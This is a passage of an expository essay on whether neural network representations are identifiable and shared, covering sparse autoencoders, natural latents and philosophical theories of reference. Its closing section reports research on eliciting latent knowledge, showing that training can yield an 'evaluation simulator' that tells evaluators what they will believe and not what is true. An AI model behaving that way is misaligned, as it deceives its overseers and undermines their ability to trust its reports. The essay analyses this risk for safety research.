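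It is less clear whether real language models have directions with no effect at all. J has a row for each token and a column for each activation, so it has far more rows than columns, and there may be no nonzero vector that it sends to zero. In a last layer that meets the diversity condition, every change to the embedding alters some prediction. The slopes also differ between prompts, and v₀ would need to have no effect on the output for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead look for directions in which activations hardly vary across 200 prompts. But the activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 200 directions, and pushing them in an unused direction may still change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and lack of effect.

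They steered the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and used other models to score the resulting text. They then added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to v. Averaged over the traits, this changed the scores by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also compared v with the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the vectors' effects differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations.

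These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A vector of length 1 may be short compared with v. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as v, the logits moved 54 to 105 percent as much as they had with v. They note that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even more, but this also removes v's effect. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much. And on prompts like those used to extract v, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7.

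A trait score reduces thousands of logits to one number, so many vectors can produce the same score. Successful steering shows that a vector influences a trait, but not that the model uses that vector's direction to represent it.

### Planning without knowing the axes

Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner can sometimes ignore the rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined. In their setting, a plan is a sequence of actions. Its cost is the expected sum of a charge ℓ(z, a) for each state z and action a, plus a final charge ℓ_T(z) for the last state. The planner sees only the rotated state Qz. The theorem assumes that rotating or reflecting the state never changes the costs:

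ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) and ℓ_T(Rz) = ℓ_T(z) for every orthogonal R.

Each plan then leads to the same future states as in the true coordinates, only rotated, and has the same cost, so the optimal plan is also the same.

This condition is very restrictive. With two or more latent variables, any state can be rotated into any other state at the same distance from the origin, so the costs can depend on the state only through that distance. The goal "keep position and brightness close to zero" is allowed, but "move the lamp to position 2" is not, because the states (2, 0) and (0, 2) would have to cost the same.

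Giving the goal as a picture avoids part of the problem, because the network encodes the goal with the same unknown rotation as the current state. The distance between the two codes therefore equals the true distance between the state and the goal. The theorem as worded does not quite cover this case, since the goal's code must rotate along with the state's, but the same proof works.

Klindt and colleagues tested this on the simulated robot arm. For 30 random pairs of start and goal, they drew a straight line between the two codes and looked up the images whose codes were nearest to points on the line. With an encoder trained on Gaussian joint angles, the arm's path was about as short as one planned from the true angles. An encoder trained on a controller's movements gave longer paths. Across encoders, the paths were shorter when a linear readout recovered the angles better.

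A straight line stays straight under any linear map, so the test mainly shows that a linear code is useful. Distances matter more when a planner must choose between goals. If it has to reach the nearer of two lamp settings, shearing the code could change which one it chooses. The theorem also assumes that the planner has the rule for how each action changes the state, which the identifiability result for LeJEPA doesn't provide.

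Even with a goal picture, the distance to it counts errors in position and brightness equally. Someone who cares only about position has to find the direction that encodes position, which requires anchors.

### How many anchors fix the map?

Suppose two networks each have a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, and their codes differ by an unknown map from a known class. The table shows how many numbers we would need to specify the map and how many exact pairs of corresponding codes would determine it.

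| Class | Free numbers | Pairs needed | Free numbers left after 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permutations | None, but 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ × 4,096! candidates | 1 | None |
| Orthogonal maps | 8,386,560 | 4,096 | 4,791,060 |
| Invertible linear maps | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | 12,681,216 |
| Smooth invertible maps | Infinitely many | No finite number is enough | Infinitely many |

A linear map is a matrix A with 4,096 × 4,096 entries. If the columns of X are the first network's vectors and the columns of Y are the second network's corresponding vectors, then Y = AX. If X has 4,096 linearly independent columns, it is invertible, so A = YX⁻¹ is fully determined. With fewer pairs of vectors, A is undetermined in every direction outside the span of the first network's vectors. If the map also includes a constant shift, determining it takes one more pair.

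An orthogonal map has only about half as many free numbers, 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, but determining it takes just as many pairs. The pairs are partly redundant because we know that the map preserves lengths and angles. The first pair supplies 4,095 new numbers, the second 4,094, and so on. After 4,095 independent pairs, the only thing left undetermined is whether the map reflects the last direction, so those pairs are enough if we can rule out reflections.

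The number of possible signed permutations is a poor guide to how many anchors we need. For 4,096 activations, that number has 14,253 digits, but one exact anchor pair can identify the right permutation and signs if its activations all have different nonzero absolute values. We can sort the activations by absolute value in both networks, match them in order and compare their signs.

Real pairs are noisy, so a reliable fit needs more of them. We also need extra pairs to check that the codes are linearly related at all, because the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues implies that some linear map fits 4,096 linearly independent pairs perfectly even if the networks have nothing in common.

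If both networks accept the same inputs, we can easily get more pairs of codes by running both on more text or pictures. But these pairs only let us translate one code into the other. To read a fact about the world, such as the lamp's position, we need inputs for which we know that fact. A linear probe for one quantity has 4,096 weights, and each labelled input gives one equation for them, so solving for them exactly takes 4,096 suitable labels.

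Labels are hardest to get where the readout would be most useful. Suppose a network is better than any chemist at predicting which drug candidates will fail. Chemists can label the easy cases, but they may have to wait years for trial results to label the hard ones. If the easy cases vary in only 1,000 of the representation's 4,096 directions, many probes fit all the labels but disagree with each other about the hard cases.

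This happens, for example, when every labelled lamp has a position p equal to its brightness b. A probe that reads the first coordinate and one that reads the second both fit the labels perfectly, but for a lamp at position 1 with brightness 3 they give positions of 1 and 3. A common remedy is to choose the probe with the smallest weights. In the original code that probe computes (p + b)/2, which gives 2, and in the sheared code it computes (2p + 3b)/5, which gives 2.2. Both answers are wrong, and they differ because the rule depends on the coordinates.

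### Do sparse features recur?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, together with its weight, is called a feature. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. Like independent component analysis, the method uses the distribution of the activations to choose among possible axes.

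If the best dictionary were unique apart from the order of its features, we could read features from two rotated copies of a network without any anchors. Rotating the activations and the dictionary together doesn't change the reconstruction error or the weight on each feature, so the same features would be active for the same inputs. Retraining an autoencoder on the same network tests whether the dictionary is unique.

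Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. They found that 42 percent of features were shared for a dictionary of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, and 30 percent for one of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features appeared in only one run. Many unshared features still had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its partner in another run was only 0.10.

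Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. They compared only the decoder directions, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose. The type of autoencoder also mattered:

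| How the autoencoder limits active features | Average number active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation (ReLU) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Nested limits (HierarchicalTopK) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold per feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number per token (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

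In these four cases, the autoencoders that reconstructed the activations better were less reproducible. More training helped only up to a point, and with TopK about 8 percent of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations of those features could still score well, so a plausible description is not evidence that a feature will recur.

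Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different choices of axes within the same subspace. They illustrated this with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Retrained autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was partly reproducible. In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features also closely approximated those of other runs. That subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of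 the layer's width, so agreement on it is a much weaker constraint than agreement on single features. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim this explains every unstable feature.

Results also vary widely between networks. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings, including the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Depending on the setting, 50, 211 or 368 of the features passed its test in all four other training runs. These features usually explained more of the layer's variance than an equal number chosen for high cosine similarity across runs.

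All these comparisons keep the underlying network fixed. The cosine between feature directions from different networks is meaningless until their spaces are aligned. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) therefore train the autoencoders of different models together. They find that success at translating one model's vectors into the other's does not reliably bring success at matching individual features, or vice versa.

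Their training methods also failed to match individual inputs on real data when using only the overall distributions of vectors. Adding pairs for as little as 1 percent of the data recovered the match. But 1 percent of a million inputs is 10,000 pairs, more than twice the number that would determine an exact linear map between two layers with 4,096 coordinates.

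## Does a shared representation settle what it is about?

Anchors help us find the map between two networks' representations, but only if a map exists. Two models can make the same predictions even when no function translates one's variables into the other's. A theorem from 2025 gives conditions under which two models must share a variable. But even a shared variable that rises as a lamp moves to the right could stand for the lamp's position, the position of the bright patch in the picture, or anything else that changes in step with them. Philosophers have long asked what words and thoughts stand for, and the same question applies to these variables.

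### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each build a generative model of the same data. Their models make identical predictions but may use different latent variables. Alice and Bob agree to split the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the two halves of a picture, and each reasoner's latent variable must explain everything that connects the parts. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

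She can be sure exactly when hers is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Two distant regions have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by measuring those in the other.

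The proof is short if both conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice's latent variable equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂). Bob's latent variable explains the connection between the parts, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent variable therefore determines a single value of Alice's.

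Alice needs redundancy to get the guarantee. Without it, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so hers would have to be a function of X₂ as well.

If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are the same only up to an invertible map. This map need not be linear or even smooth. For example, Alice might record the temperature in degrees and Bob its logarithm. Under the theorem, they share a variable but not necessarily a geometry. The map can also be far more complicated than the simple readouts that Li and colleagues require, for example if Bob's latent is the raw left half of a picture.

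### A coin tossed two thousand times

The guarantee still holds approximately when its conditions are met with small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. Suppose each part of the data leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent variable, and the parts still share at most ε_med bits of information once we know Bob's variable. Then Bob's variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

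In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Let Bob's latent variable be the bias. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent. Let Alice's latent variable be whether heads or tails were more common in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

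Alice's variable, "mostly heads", is redundant but does not mediate. Even if we already know it, seeing 900 heads in the first batch gives us a further reason to expect about 900 in the second. The bias mediates perfectly, but we cannot determine its exact value from any finite batch. An approximate calculation shows that rounding the bias gives a compromise between the two conditions.

| Latent variable | Uncertainty left by one batch (bits) | Information the batches still share (bits) |
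|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above ½ | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Bias to the nearest of 10 equal intervals | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Bias to the nearest of 20 equal intervals | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Exact bias | Infinite | 0 |

Without any latent variable, the batches share 3.9 bits. More tosses don't remove the trade-off, because they also reveal finer differences in the bias. With 100,000 tosses per batch and 100 intervals, the two errors are about the same as for ten intervals in the table, although the batches share 7.2 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a coin or die to be an approximate natural latent, but its errors become small only relative to the information the batches share.

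The result also depends on how we split the data. If each toss were a separate part, the bias would fail badly, because a single toss reveals little about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into two large parts, which also gives tighter bounds.

### Which concepts qualify?

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ always equals some quantity computed from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. Good candidates are quantities that can be measured in many places or that persist over time. For example, we can tell the colour of a bicycle from almost any patch of its frame. If a system scrambles most details of its state but conserves one quantity, that quantity can be computed from either its early state or its late one.

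A fact recorded in only one place, such as a scratch in one corner of a picture or the speed of a single molecule, fails the redundancy condition. A widely recorded fact can still fail to mediate. Suppose a lamp lights two walls, and either wall reveals the lamp's colour. If the lamp's brightness also affects both walls, knowing the colour doesn't make the two walls independent. Knowing both colour and brightness might, so a natural latent may combine things we have separate words for.

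Some worlds have no exact natural latent. In the Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues, the latent variables of two views are correlated, but any pair of values is possible, so no quantity that varies can always have the same value in both views. LeJEPA nevertheless recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. Two networks can therefore share variables without an exact natural latent, but something else, such as the training objective, must make them agree.

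Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents may explain why different minds use similar concepts. A natural latent contains as little information as a mediating variable can, so a system with limited capacity might tend to represent it. This is plausible, but they did no experiments on neural networks. Their theorem also assumes that the latent variable of one agent, Bob, explains everything the parts of the data have in common, and a layer of a real network might not do that.

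### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

If two networks do share a variable, we can still ask what it is about. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even complete knowledge of how people use a word would not settle what it refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts his best-known example, in which a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits every observation equally well, because an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is.

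The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would rule out rabbit parts only if the translator has correctly identified the phrase for "is the same as". The phrase might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" is also the right answer if "gavagai" means a rabbit part. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, not merely that we cannot discover it. He assumed that if the physical facts do not settle what a word means, nothing does, and that the relevant facts are about observable behaviour.

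Quine also argued that two translators can correctly translate all of a speaker's sentences about immediate observations and still attribute different theories to the speaker, as long as both theories predict the same observations. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence doesn't uniquely determine a theory in any science, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we choose a physical theory, it fixes the facts about trees but still doesn't determine the translation.

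We can inspect a network's weights and activations as well as its behaviour, so we have more evidence than Quine's translator had. But another argument, which Reynolds identifies as Quine's favourite in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, doesn't depend on how much behaviour we observe. It uses a proxy function, which replaces every object with a different one. For example, we could take every word for a lamp to refer to the spot on the floor below it, and take "is bright" to mean "is below something bright". Every sentence stays true or false as before because the two changes cancel, just as transforming a language model's embeddings and unembeddings together leaves its predictions unchanged.

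David Lewis replied that some interpretations are better because they refer to more natural properties. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to green things up to some date and to blue things after it. Until that date, "green" and "grue" fit the same observations, but Lewis would choose "green" because green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. He is using a fact about the world to choose between interpretations, so the representation alone still does not determine its meaning.

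*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of structure, starting from conscious experience. A brain state that amounts to seeing a red square cannot equally well amount to seeing a green triangle, whatever an outside observer says, so something internal must settle its content. The paper proposes that relations between states might do this. Structure can rule out many interpretations, just as it can single out one matching between two sets of codes. But a lamp's position and its shadow's position can have exactly the same structure, and the relations within a network don't determine which of the two it represents. It also matters which relations the argument needs, since You and colleagues found that models agree more on which inputs are related than on the distances between them.

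### Dog, or dog or fox?

A natural response is that a representation refers to whatever causes it. Similarity alone cannot determine what it refers to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* shows with an example from Dennis Stampe. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera.

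Most internal states have more than one cause. Suppose a state occurs when a dog is in view and occasionally when a fox is in view at dusk. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the fox causes a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or fox at dusk", and there is no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Causes also form chains. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the internal state. We need a reason to say that the state represents the dog and not the image. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine theories that define content purely by probabilities and causes. They call solving both problems together the hard problem for such theories.

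One proposal is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the fox at dusk but not the image on the retina, which is also present under normal conditions. It also doesn't explain why the state should mean "dog" and not "dog in good light". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution to these problems is generally accepted.

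### What this means for representational convergence

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the disjunction problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Suppose two image networks both respond to foxes at dusk as they do to dogs. Their representations could match perfectly whether both represent dogs and mistake the foxes for dogs, or both represent "dog or fox at dusk" and make no mistake. A similarity score compares how two networks organise their inputs, so it cannot show which description is correct. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

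They also think the chance similarity found by Gröger and colleagues makes this worry matter in practice. But chance similarity is a different problem, because calibration can correct for it, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even if two networks matched perfectly and not by chance.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share structure but deny that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They point to words without referents. The vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, so the two languages share this structure even though there are no dragons. Words such as "hot" and "cold" may describe our reactions more than the world, since the same water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. Words such as "if" and "the" do not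 seem to refer to anything. Words that do refer may still pick out categories that are far from fundamental, as "grue" does.

These examples are strong objections to the claim that every shared feature corresponds to something fundamental. They are weaker objections to a more modest reading of the hypothesis, which Landau and Keren recognise, that networks are converging on one statistical model of what produces their data. A statistical model of human writing should include the relation between dragons and serpents, because people write about both. Ramidi and Scharp may also accept too much. They take success with simple maps as a sign that representations from different modalities are nearly identical in structure, but the measured agreement between vision and language models is much weaker than that.

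### Causes, uses and interventions

Ramidi and Scharp offer a historical explanation. Things that occur together in the world occur together in human experience, and people then write about and photograph them together. Networks learn similar structures because their data have this common origin. In their view, a representation is about whatever played the right part in producing it. This account can explain why a caption model's "dog" refers to dogs even though the model has never received a picture of one. It also means the shared structure may be specifically human. For instance, ordinary cameras record only wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres because those are the wavelengths people see.

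If what a representation is about depends on its history, identical representations can have different contents. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical copy of a person. Similarly, a network's weights could match those of a trained network by coincidence. Every similarity score between the two networks would be perfect, but on a strictly historical theory only the trained one would represent anything.

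Landau and Keren prefer theories in which use also matters. On Nicholas Shea's theory, the swamp copy has no settled contents at first but acquires them as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. A state in an image network might represent dogs because later layers use it to label dogs and training rewarded that use. The fox at dusk causes an error because it makes the network fail at this task. Landau and Keren therefore doubt that we can assess what a state represents without specifying a task, and they recommend tracing how other parts of the network use the state.

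Interventions can separate causes that normally occur together. If a lamp's position and brightness always change together, moving the lamp without changing its brightness reveals which of them a unit tracks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents facing such interventions. It applies to agents whose best decision depends on the state of their environment. In almost all such environments, an agent that acts nearly optimally after every change in how the environment works must have beliefs that approximate the true causal relations. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's decision affects only its own reward.

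But interventions alone do not solve the problem of causal chains. Suppose we move a lamp while holding a photograph in front of the camera so that its picture stays the same. A network that receives only the picture will not respond, so by this test every such network represents the picture rather than the lamp. To say that it represents the lamp's position and has now made a mistake, we have to appeal to its task. Interventions also cannot separate a rabbit from its undetached parts, because removing one removes the other. This ambiguity matters much less than the one between a lamp and its picture, since for most practical readouts both interpretations give the same answer to "is a rabbit there?"

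### Eliciting what a model knows

The same difference arises when developers train a model to answer questions about things they cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues study this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, with causal diagrams whose variables describe the environment. Developers ask the model for the value of one variable. They observe only some of the variables, so their feedback can depend only on those. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability.

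Suppose developers train a network to report a lamp's position, and an evaluator checks its answers with a camera. During training the camera is always right. At least two policies then earn the maximum reward:

- Report where the lamp most probably is.
- Report where the evaluator will think the lamp is.

The two policies differ only when the evaluator is wrong, for example if someone later covers the camera with a photograph. Friedl and colleagues call a model that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator. They prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, even if all the feedback during training was correct. This can happen if the evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method does not favor any of the models that perform optimally in training over the others.

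If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, the model earns more reward by giving the evaluator's wrong answer than by giving the honest one. In that case, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. This second result also relies on the assumptions of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

The first result shows that there is a risk, but not how often it will occur. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others. They might favour honesty if it is simpler to learn than predicting the evaluator, but they could also favour the simulator. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a sufficiently capable model has enough information to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers can therefore reward honesty by rewarding correct answers where they can check the truth, but this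 doesn't guarantee that the model will remain honest where they can't.

The impossibility result covers training methods that judge a model only by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out reading the lamp's position from the activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. However, if the evaluator is right about every labelled lamp, a probe for the evaluator's opinion fits the labels as well as one for the lamp's true position. To tell the two probes apart, developers would need either cases where the evaluator is wrong and they know the truth from another source, or some other reason to prefer one probe.

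The theorem also assumes that the model and the developers use the same set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Natural latents might justify the first assumption for some concepts, but they would not settle which variable a question refers to. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be when a question is about a variable the model doesn't have. Consulting a second model would not remove the risk that a model reports what its evaluator would think instead of what is true. If both models learned from the same evaluator, both could do this, and their answers and representations could match perfectly.
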